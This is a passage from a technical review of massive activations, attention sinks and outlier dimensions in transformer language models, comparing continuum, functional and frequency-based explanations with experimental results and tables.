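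The series also varies training length along with size. From 130 to 350 million parameters, the number of training steps triples and the first token's maximum grows by a factor of 5.7. From 350 million to 1.4 billion, the model is four times larger but trains for fewer steps, and the maximum grows by a factor of only 1.4. Training length may therefore matter as much as size.

Model size does not reliably predict the largest activation magnitude. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that this magnitude does not rise steadily with the number of parameters in Gemma2. At each of three sizes, it rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and fell again in Qwen3.5. Gemma3 has higher values than Gemma2 at both sizes compared, but the comparison is not strict because the Gemma3 checkpoints had also been instruction-tuned.

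Networks without attention give the continuum view some support. Fahradyan and colleagues found disproportionately large activations in a small residual network trained to classify handwritten digits and in ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier. The large values in ResNet18 increase from each layer to the next, with no single layer where they originate. If this is the same phenomenon as in language models, it can't depend on attention and need not start suddenly. Whether it is the same is very uncertain, because these networks process a single input at a time and have no first token or attention sink to compare with those in language models.

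### A gap that opens during training

McClendon and colleagues make the fullest case for a continuum in their October 2026 study. They reject using a threshold to settle the question, because a threshold makes the largest value a distinct category by definition. Instead, they compute isolation among the 15 largest channels of the sink token, at the layer where the max-to-median ratio is highest.

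Across eight checkpoints of Pythia-410m, isolation (the gap below the leading channels) rose from near 1 to about 17. The max-to-median ratio had nearly reached its maximum by about step 10,000, but isolation kept rising long afterward. Pythia-1.4B also began with isolation near 1.

The two measures differ because the gap opened as other large channels shrank. The three leading channels held 55 per cent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at the end of training. Over that period, the combined size of all the other channels fell about ninefold relative to those three. The channels ranked fourth to twelfth at step 16,000 shrank at different times, so the gap widened continuously rather than jumping at one step. The max-to-median ratio hardly changed because a few channels shrinking towards the bulk barely affect the median.

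This is good evidence that a gap in a finished model need not have been there from the start. The fourth-largest channel was once close enough to the top three to count as one of them on any measure of size, but it later collapsed. Someone who examined the model only at step 143,000 would have seen three channels that looked like a separate class, with no others of intermediate size.

The history does not prove that the surviving channels and the rest had the same cause, though. The three survivors were already the three largest channels by about step 4,000 and remained so. Perhaps a separate mechanism was already acting on them and took a long time to show. McClendon and colleagues looked for a difference between the survivors and large channels that later collapsed. The two groups overlapped in how strongly the optimiser's updates maintained them against weight decay (a steady shrinking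 of the weights during training), and the gradients on the weights that produce them were also comparable. McClendon and colleagues regard the selection of survivors as unexplained. So far, the continuum view explains how the gap opens but not why these particular channels end up above it.

The measurement calls for some caution because the isolation figures come from a single passage of text, and the layer could change between checkpoints, so part of the rise might come from comparing different layers. The max-to-median ratio had also not completely stopped growing. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* reports that it still climbs slowly in the middle layers of Pythia models at the end of training. Neither detail is likely to overturn the result, since the finished Pythia models that McClendon and colleagues examined, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters,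 have a few large channels above a collapsed bulk.

Earlier in training, channel sizes look much more like a continuum. McClendon and colleagues trained three models, with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters, for between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, and none developed a wide gap. In the 51-million-parameter model, nearly every sizeable channel grew and then shrank (all 98 at layer 2 and 382 of 398 at layer 5). Larger channels tended to peak later, and the massive activation was at the far end of this trend. The trend was noisy, though, and it excludes channels that would have peaked after step 40,000.

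The eight largest channels also all declined, keeping between 78 and 89 per cent of their peak magnitude by the end of the run, and the massive activation was within that range. If a separate mechanism had sustained it, one would expect it to have kept a noticeably larger share of its peak than the channels just below it.

### Comparing channels of equal size

The zeroing experiments on trained language models did not compare massive activations with other channels of similar magnitude. McClendon and colleagues could make that comparison in their 51-million-parameter model because it had no gap in magnitude between the largest channels and the rest.

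For a property that varies with magnitude, they fitted the trend using only channels well below the massive activation, then checked whether the largest channels departed from it. Including the next-largest channels in the fit can bend the trend and create a false exception. They also required at least ten channels in each group before reporting a difference, because twice a difference that looked clear had disappeared in a larger sample.

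The channel that carries the massive activation has a normalisation gain typical of its magnitude. Learned gain falls steadily with magnitude across all channels. At the layer where the massive activation is largest, its channel has a gain of 0.69, and the eight largest channels have gains between 0.65 and 0.84. The gain looks like a special correction for one oversized channel only when it is compared with that of the median channel, which is about 1.25.

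#### The effect on the gradient

Under Chen, Lin and Yao's bound, normalisation weakens the gradient at a token in inverse proportion to the token's rms. If the actual gradient at the sink token follows that rule, its size multiplied by the rms should be the same whichever channel is removed. To test this, McClendon and colleagues removed a channel by zeroing the weights that write to it in every layer, then ran one forward and one backward pass on 24 sequences without further training. They did this separately for the massive activation and for the six next-largest channels.

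The product was 0.94 with the massive activation removed, and ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 with one of the other channels removed. The massive activation therefore has no large effect on the gradient beyond its contribution to the token's overall size, and the other large channels contribute to that size too.

The result is weaker evidence for the inverse relation itself, because removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5 per cent. Even if the gradient did not depend on the rms at all, the product would have stayed constant to within about 5 per cent, and the measured products vary by slightly more than that. A convincing test would need to change the rms severalfold. McClendon and colleagues also measured the whole gradient at the sink token's vector, including the part that bypasses the next block, which the bound does not cover.

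#### The response to being pushed

The remaining controls test whether training actively maintains the massive activation. McClendon and colleagues took a saved checkpoint, either zeroed or doubled the weights that write to the activation's channel, and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps at a fixed learning rate. Training rebuilt the channel after the weights were zeroed. It also reduced the channel after they were doubled, provided the model had reached the stage where magnitudes were declining. Both responses were stronger than for a random channel whose weights had the same overall size.

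This comparison did not separate a channel's identity from the size of its activation, because a channel with equally large weights can have a much smaller activation. The apparent regulation may not be specific to massive activations. McClendon and colleagues therefore compared two ways of raising the sink token's rms by the same amount. They either doubled the massive activation alone or multiplied the 16 largest channels by a common factor, chosen to match the first increase to within about 3 per cent. Doubling the massive activation changed the direction of the token's vector 11 times as much as scaling the 16 channels.

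After 300 steps, training had removed 73 per cent of the excess rms in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. The pull therefore seems to depend mainly on the token's total size, and little on which channels supply it or how far the vector has turned. A small random channel recovered by only about 20 per cent, which is consistent with a response that grows with size.

The 16 largest channels include the massive activation, so the comparison was not between it and a separate channel of equal size. But in the second case the massive activation supplied only part of the excess, and much of the excess would have remained if training had corrected that channel alone.

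A more serious limitation is that the matched comparison covers only the upward push. In the test of whether training rebuilds a zeroed channel, the only control was the random channel with equally large weights. Nobody has yet shown that training would restore another channel of the same magnitude just as readily. If it did not, training would preserve the massive activation in a way that it does not preserve channels of similar size, even in a model with no gap in its activation magnitudes.

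### From small models to mature ones

All the magnitude-matched controls come from the 51-million-parameter model, which was trained on about 2 billion tokens. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that these controls do not establish the same behaviour in mature models with a gap. This is a serious limitation, because massive activations look most like a separate kind in those models.

If removing one channel lowers a token's rms by 5 per cent, that channel held about a tenth of the token's squared length. In the finished Pythia-410m, three channels hold 99 per cent of the squared length, so removing all three would reduce the rms to about a tenth of its value. The massive activation is therefore one contributor among many in the small model, whereas these three channels dominate in the finished Pythia-410m.

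The conclusion about gradients carries over to mature models more easily than the conclusion about regulation. The bound on the gradient depends only on the token's total rms, not on how many channels supply it. No such formula describes how training responds to an enlarged channel. That response could change once a few channels dominate, and only an experiment on a mature model could show whether it does.

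In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested what happens when a model has less need to keep large constants in its working space, a question McClendon and colleagues left open. Vemula split the residual stream into a part that blocks could freely overwrite and a protected store from which the model produced its output. If massive activations arose only because a single stream has to serve as both workspace and store, this split should have removed them. But models with 160 and 290 million parameters still developed an outlier in a fixed channel at the first token, inside the protected store.

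Vemula takes this as a sign that massive activations are functional. The result does count against the idea that they are a by-product of an overloaded stream, but it could also fit a continuum view. The protected store accumulates outputs across layers much as the ordinary stream does, so the same growth process could enlarge its channels. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the massive activations with other large channels in the protected store.

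Differences between models are also hard to reconcile with the continuum view. If an activation's effect depended only on its size, removing the largest ones would do the most damage. Owen and colleagues report that activations in the Gemma-3 models exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that float16 can represent. Yet with the BOS token present, zeroing the massive activations of Gemma-3-12B raised its perplexity on WikiText only from 5.49 to 5.52. Zeroing those of LLaMA2-7B makes the model useless, although its largest values are only around 2,600.

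The comparison is imperfect, because later blocks in Gemma-3 may write the zeroed values again. Even so, a difference this large makes it unlikely that magnitude alone predicts how much a model depends on an activation. A defender of the continuum would have to limit the claim to channels within the same model, where the small-model controls support it.

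## The view that function, not size, makes them special

According to a third view, massive activations are special because of their function, and their size is only a consequence of it. A block often has little to contribute to a particular token, so a model needs a way to reduce the block's contribution. Softmax and RMSNorm offer no direct way to do this, because attention weights must sum to one and RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before the gains are applied. During training, the model instead learns to make one extreme value take up most of the fixed sum or length, and to discard that value afterward.

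If this view is right, a model that has another way to reduce contributions should not develop extreme values. Researchers can test that prediction by retraining models, and most results support it. It is less clear whether the results also show that massive activations are a separate kind of activation.

### How an attention head adds nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, developed the idea by studying BERT-base, a text encoder with 109 million parameters. They recorded every feed-forward output in layers 10 and 11 that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97 per cent of these outliers fell at full stops, commas and the marker that separates two sentences. They then examined the attention head they associated with the most affected channel, although the association is loose because BERT mixes the outputs of its heads before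 adding them to the residual stream. This head gave nearly all its attention to the same tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero.

Suppose a head gives weight a to a sink whose value vector is v_s, and let v̄ be the average that the head would have computed from the other tokens alone. Then

output = a · v_s + (1 − a) · v̄.

If v_s is close to zero, only the second term remains, so the output still points in the direction of v̄ but is scaled by 1 − a. At a = 0.99, the head adds a hundredth of what it would have added without the sink. In other cases the head gave part of its weight to ordinary tokens, so it updated some tokens and left the rest almost unchanged.

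A sink must score much higher than the other tokens to get 99 per cent of the attention weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the other tokens all have equal scores, a sink that scores 7 higher gets 52 per cent of the weight, and one that scores 11.5 higher gets 99 per cent. Each further tenfold cut in the head's output requires the difference in scores to grow by another 2.3, so an output of exactly zero would require an infinite difference.

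Bondarenko and colleagues argue that this need for large differences produces the large activations. The head computes its scores from normalised vectors. Normalisation shrinks what earlier blocks have written, so the preceding feed-forward block must write a very large value for the sink to still stand out. Because softmax never outputs exactly zero, the gradient never vanishes, and the outliers should keep growing as long as training continues.

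The last step is doubtful. Once a channel dominates its vector, normalisation cancels nearly all of its further growth, so growing from 500 to 2,600 would hardly make the sink more distinct. The values also do not always grow. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its largest activation was smaller (1,848 against 3,818), although more of its heads had sinks.

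The account also fits a small vision transformer, in which Bondarenko and colleagues found outliers mostly at uninformative patches, such as pieces of background. A head in the next layer put most of its attention on those patches, and their value vectors were smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, took up the diagnosis and proposed a simpler remedy. He objected that softmax forces every head to add something, even when it has nothing to add, and suggested putting an extra 1 in the denominator:

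a_j = exp(z_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(z_k)).

The 1 in the denominator acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If three tokens each score −5, ordinary softmax still gives each of them a third of the weight. Miller's version gives each about 0.7 per cent, so the head outputs almost nothing. The ratios between the tokens' weights stay the same. Miller was "99.44% sure" that the change would solve the outlier problem, but he ran no experiments.

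### The sink as a key bias

Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are shorter. Short keys normally produce low attention scores, but the first token scores highly because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the sink as a key bias, meaning a fixed key that absorbs surplus attention and whose value adds almost nothing.

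An explicit key bias should then be able to replace the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already given each head its own learned key and value in 2024, which reduced massive activations. Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately by training Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, with different additions to the attention.

| Addition | Sink ratio at the addition | Sink ratio at the first token | Massive activations |
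|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | yes |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | yes, at the learned token |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | no |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | yes |

All five models reached nearly the same validation loss, 3.72 or 3.73. A learned key drew the sink away from the first token and prevented massive activations, even when its value was zero, while a learned value alone changed almost nothing.

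The learned token passes through every layer like any other token, and massive activations formed on it. Registers, which Timothée Darcet and others proposed for vision transformers in 2023, are also learned tokens, added alongside the image patches. If they work the same way, the large values are still necessary but form on the registers instead of the patches.

Gu and colleagues then kept the learned key but gave it a fixed, nonzero value vector. With a vector of length 1, the sink ratio at the learned key was 70.0 per cent. It fell to 44.4 per cent at length 5 and 1.5 per cent at length 20, while the ratio at the first token rose to 25.9 per cent. Massive activations also returned. This is some of the best evidence for the functional view, because the key was available throughout, but the model stopped using it once attending to it no longer left the output close to zero.

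Some other evidence for a constant bias is weaker than it looks. The KVSink analysis, cited in the survey by Su and colleagues, isolated what the sink tokens add to each head's output and found that it points in nearly the same direction at every position in the text. With a single sink this is bound to happen, because the head adds the same value vector every time and only the weight changes, so the result is informative only when several sinks share the attention. Comparing directions also leaves out the size of the weight, which determines how far the head's output falls.

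### Why a model might need to limit mixing

A head may have nothing useful to add, and adding something could also do harm. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging can make their vectors more and more alike. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help a model avoid this over-mixing.

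Suppose every layer moves each token's vector a tenth of the way towards the average of all tokens. After 32 layers, the difference between two tokens is 3.4 per cent of its original size. If a sink takes 90 per cent of the attention, so that each layer moves the vectors only a hundredth of the way, 72 per cent of the difference remains. Real layers also add new information, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

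Over-mixing would explain why doing nothing is so often useful. It also implies that a model trained to predict only at positions far into a text should need sinks at least as much as other models, because tokens there have more tokens to mix with. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found far fewer sinks in models trained this way, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Rescaling through the normaliser

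In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from softmax to RMSNorm. They use the term "outlier-driven rescaling" for the way one oversized entry shrinks all the others, and they apply it mainly to outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks.

The table extends the earlier example to other sizes of the large channel. The other 4,095 channels still have magnitude 1.

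| Large channel | Its share of the squared length | Other channels after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| 64 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 200 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.064 |

The normalised vector is as long as before, because the large channel has taken the length that the others lost. To weaken the next block's input, the model must also suppress the large channel, which it can do with a small gain. Let r be the channel's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, let g_max be the largest gain, and suppose that the channel's own gain is at most ε times g_max. Qiu and colleagues show that

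rms(output) ≤ g_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²).

When the channel's value is 1,000, r² is 0.996. If the channel's gain is as large as any other, ε is 1 and the bound stays at g_max however large the channel becomes. If ε is 0.004, the bound falls to 0.064 · g_max, and the next block receives an input nearly sixteen times weaker.

The gain of 0.004 is realistic. Qiu and colleagues found that channel 304 in a model with 24.6 billion parameters was large across all tokens. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. The small gain plays the same role here as the sink's near-zero value vector does in attention.

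To test the account, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Some had gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by learned factors between 0 and 1. They also designed two changes to RMSNorm. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned factor before normalisation, so a channel can dominate the rms without being large in the residual stream. GatedNorm multiplies each entry after normalisation by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalised vector. GatedNorm adds only about 0.2 per cent to the parameter count.

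| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Baseline, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Baseline, clipped at 100 | – | training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping caps every activation at a fixed size during training. Training failed in the baseline with a cap of 100, but with gated attention even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Clipping therefore did far less harm when the model had another way to turn attention down. The other runs differ in loss by a few thousandths, which is too little to be strong evidence individually.

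The learned gains also fit the account. With PreAffine, one channel had a factor of 7.19 before normalisation and a gain of 0.06 after it, so the model had moved the large value from the residual stream into its parameters. With GatedNorm, the model no longer had an oversized channel to suppress, and the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73.

Qiu and colleagues go too far in calling this kind of rescaling essential for training. Their evidence includes models that replace RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately, so that no channel can shrink another. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216, an increase in perplexity from about 7.1 to 9.2. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, perplexity was 10.0 with DynamicTanh and 10.1 for the baseline. Qiu and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to about a ninth of the baseline's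 to keep training stable, which may account for some of the increase in loss. They also acknowledge that they have not explained why a network needs rescaling.

The benefits are clearer in larger models. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, trained on 500 billion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. After conversion to four-bit weights and activations, the scores were 50.9 without GatedNorm and 53.4 with it, so most of the advantage was present before the conversion.

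### Changing softmax and adding gates

Gu and colleagues changed attention more directly by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to sum to one. In their 60-million-parameter model, the sink ratio fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, it rose to 30.2 per cent. Both runs used the same function, so making the weights sum to one must be at least part of the cause of sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, switching to sigmoid attention reduced the sink ratio from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and removed massive activations, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

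Bondarenko and colleagues kept softmax but stretched its output slightly below zero and then set the negative values to zero. The setting that worked best in BERT zeroed every weight below about 0.029, so a head could add nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 35 or more tokens. Stretching the output above one instead, so that weights could reach exactly one, hardly changed the outliers.

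They also tried a gate, a small learned function for each head that multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The simplest version adds only about 9,000 parameters to BERT-base, although Miller dismissed this remedy on the grounds that it would add millions. The table gives the largest value in the outputs of the attention layers.

| Model | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Gate |
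|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M | 340 | 63.2 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer | 359 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Task performance stayed the same or improved slightly in all but one case. In OPT-125M, a small language model, clipped softmax raised perplexity from 15.8 to 16.3. It also lowered the largest value but raised kurtosis about elevenfold, so the outliers stood out more from the other values. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain this.

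Gates also work in much larger training runs. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks when a query-dependent gate multiplied the attention output. The paper attributes this to the gate's sparsity, meaning that many of its values are close to zero.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues replicated the result in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and added the most important control for the functional view. They compared gates that depended on the token's current representation with gates that were either learned constants or depended only on the token's position or original embedding.

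| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current representation, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current representation, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current representation, one gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, one gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
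| Position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned gate that responds to the current context. A fixed gate cannot turn a head down for one token and up for the next, so the model still needs the sink. One gate per token also works poorly, because it turns all heads down together.

Replacing this function does not account for all of the fall in the largest activation, because the fixed gates halved that activation while hardly affecting the sinks. The fair comparison for the per-channel gate is therefore with the fixed one. On that comparison, the largest activation still falls by a factor of 9.5, from 1,922 to 202, compared with a factor of 19 for the full fall from 3,818.

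The size of the effect also differs between studies. In the 2-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, gated attention reduced the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800. They attribute what remained to outlier dimensions, which a gate on attention does not replace. This does not explain why so little remained in the 7-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate about 14 times higher, which might have contributed to the difference.

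### Substitutes in released models

Two recent families of open models include such a substitute. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned term in the denominator of softmax, in effect a trainable version of Miller's 1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through both and through two models without a substitute, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.

gpt-oss showed neither attention sinks nor massive activations on the actual tokens of the text. In Qwen3-Next, the sinks were weaker than in the other models and the largest activation was only 38.5, whereas two channels in Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeded 1,000 at the first token. All four models still had outlier dimensions, including channel 1572 in Qwen3-Next.

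These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled runs because the finished models differ in size, data and much else. Many of the researchers also belong to the team that built Qwen3-Next. But the pattern agrees with experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who did not help build either model family.

The result for gpt-oss may seem to conflict with the failure of fixed gates, because its extra term also stays the same for every input. The two have different effects, however. Let c be the extra term and S the sum of exp(z_j) over the tokens of the text. The head's output is then

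v̄ · S / (S + c).

S depends on the current query. If no key matches the query well, S is small and the output falls towards zero. If one key matches it well, S is much larger than c and the output hardly changes. The same c can therefore scale a head's output by different amounts for different tokens, while a fixed gate multiplies every output by the same number.

### From a use to a separate kind

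When extreme values disappear after a substitute is added, this suggests that they served the same function as the substitute. The controlled comparisons support this well, since fixed gates and key biases with long value vectors did not remove the extreme values, while similar substitutes did. A single before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, because a new component also changes how the whole network trains.

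Results from OPT are a reason not to rely on such comparisons. A gate reduced the largest value in OPT-125M from 340 to 8.7, which would suggest that the large values had an important use. But when Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in the larger OPT-6.7B, perplexity barely changed. Later blocks may have written the values again, or the two models may behave differently. The values may also arise while the model learns to turn heads down but have little use after training.

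Even a well-established function would not make massive activations a separate kind, because the rescaling formula has no threshold. A channel at 64 shrinks the others by 29 per cent and a channel at 1,000 shrinks them by 94 per cent, so the smaller channel has the same effect, only weaker. The suppression that follows can also be gradual, as it was with the learned gains in McClendon and colleagues' small model.

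Someone who thinks these features are a separate kind could answer that softmax turns a gradual difference in scores into a nearly all-or-nothing effect. In the example with 1,000 tokens, a sink that scores 5 higher than the rest gets 13 per cent of the weight, and one that scores 9 higher gets 89 per cent. A token whose large channels produce only half the necessary score would hardly work as a sink. This is a reasonable argument for treating sinks as distinct in practice, but it is weaker for the activations themselves, because their effect on the sink's normalised vector levels off long before they reach the sizes found in trained models.

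The gate experiments could be better evidence if researchers reported more than the largest activation. If a gate shrinks all the large channels at the spike token in proportion to their size, those channels probably share a function. If it removes the top two or three and leaves the next ten unchanged, those few had a separate function.

In the released models, substitutes in attention remove the values that are extreme at a few tokens but leave the channels that are large at most tokens. This division does not follow size alone, and it is incomplete because a single channel can belong to both groups. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, channel 1423 is one of the two channels that exceed 1,000 at the first token, and it is also unusually large at most other tokens.

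## Are outlier dimensions and massive activations the same thing?

An outlier dimension is a channel that is large at many tokens, while a massive activation is one huge value at one token. Both could still result from a single process, but the evidence suggests that they are loosely related. In the LLaMA2 models they occupy different channels, in some other models they share one, and researchers have mostly found different functions for them. It is not yet known whether they have a common origin in training.

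The question is hard to answer partly because researchers define outlier dimensions in different ways. Since 2021, they have identified these dimensions by learned parameters, contribution to similarity scores, magnitude, variance and median, so a result obtained under one definition may not hold under another.

### Early work on BERT and its relatives

The first studies date from 2021 and 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT and RoBERTa, the text encoders they concentrate on, normalise differently from current language models. BERT normalises the stream after each block has added its output:

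h_next = LayerNorm(h + F(h)).

In a post-norm model, LayerNorm ends by multiplying each channel by a learned gain and adding a learned bias, so a large value is not carried unchanged from layer to layer as it is in a pre-norm model. If a channel stays large across many layers, its gains and biases are usually the cause.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched for outliers among these parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if its gain and its bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such channels, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 parameters out of 110 million, but raised the loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random channels instead gave a loss of 2.31. Disabling the outlier channels in RoBERTa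 raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

Kovaleva and colleagues also compared the outliers with other large parameters, a control that most later work on massive activations lacks. When they disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base, wherever these were, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and their matching gains raised it to 3.42. The damage from removing outliers therefore does not depend only on the size of the parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because scattered deletions leave a channel working in most layers, whereas the main experiment removed it from all of them.

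BERT had come to rely on both channels, but fine-tuning its other parameters could largely make up for their loss. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the channels in a model already fine-tuned for a language task, scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, compared with 0.7 to 2.9 points when they disabled them before fine-tuning.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to large channels from a different problem. Researchers often compare two token vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, which is a sum over channels:

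cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Each term is one channel's contribution to the similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, a single channel supplied 76 per cent of the similarity between random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, on average, and three channels together supplied 97 per cent. In the last layer of XLNet, another model of the period, one channel averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. A token with typical values would have nearly 99 per cent of its vector's squared length in that one channel, so any two such tokens would look almost identical by this measure.

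Yet Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing these dominant channels hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. They zeroed a channel in one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict *BERT Busters*. That paper also found that disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as earlier layers were included.

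Timkey and van Schijndel also noticed that the dominant channels respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, where later researchers found massive activations. In GPT-2's middle layers, first tokens have an average similarity above 0.99 to one another, against 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A channel that is large only at the first token could not dominate the average similarity over random pairs, because the texts were 128 tokens long and two randomly chosen tokens would rarely both come first. If the same channels dominate that average and make first tokens so similar, then they are large at ordinary tokens and larger still at the first, which makes them both outlier dimensions and carriers of massive activations.

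### The link to word frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiments and looked for a cause. Disabling both channels lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. They then also required that disabling a channel do at least five times as much damage as usual for it to count as an outlier. Every outlier is therefore important by definition, so their results cannot show how many large channels are harmless.

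In BERT, the magnitude in channels 308 and 381 correlates with how often the token occurred in the training data, far more strongly than in randomly chosen channels. Puccetti and colleagues tested whether frequency is a cause by training three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | With the most damaging outlier disabled |
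|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after each 256-token sequence | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, half of the common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The model trained on a flatter distribution of tokens developed no very damaging outlier, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. But this model also learned from corrupted text and was worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues accept as a possible reason for the smaller drop. The middle row is harder to explain with this hypothesis, because cutting the number of separators about tenfold made one of the most frequent tokens much rarer, yet the remaining outlier became more important.

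Another of their results is evidence against word frequency being the only cause. In a vision transformer, disabling two outlier channels lowered accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent. Image patches do not come from a vocabulary, although some kinds of patch, such as plain background, are more common than others.

In BERT's tenth layer, attention maps show vertical stripes at tokens that nearly all the others attend to, often separators and punctuation. The stripes vanished when Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions. In most layers, tokens with larger values in these dimensions also tended to receive more attention. Later work on pre-norm models connects the same attention pattern with massive activations. In BERT, the dimensions that are large almost everywhere also seem to support the attention sinks, so the distinction between outlier dimensions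 and massive activations may not apply to it.

### The supposed threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) defined outlier dimensions in *LLM.int8()* while trying to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic without losing accuracy. Sun, Chen and colleagues later applied this definition to LLaMA2. Ordinary values in the *LLM.int8()* models lie between about −3.5 and 3.5. If no value falls outside that range, all 255 levels of the 8-bit scale are available for ordinary values, but a single value of 60 stretches the scale and leaves only about 15 levels for them.

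Giving each token its own quantization scale confines a massive activation's effect to the token that carries it, but it does not help with an outlier dimension, which is large at most tokens and so inflates most of the scales. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier channels in 16 bits and converted only the rest to 8 bits. In a 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 16.48 with all channels converted to 8 bits, and 12.45 with the outlier channels kept in 16 bits.

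The thresholds in their definition (a magnitude of 6, in 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent of tokens) are practical choices. Using higher precision for every channel that reached 6 was enough to stop the loss of quality. The two percentages are the values that leave exactly one outlier channel in the smallest model. The definition does not mark a natural break between outliers and other channels.

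Dettmers and colleagues applied the definition to ten models from three families, with perplexity measured on a common set of web text.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
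| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

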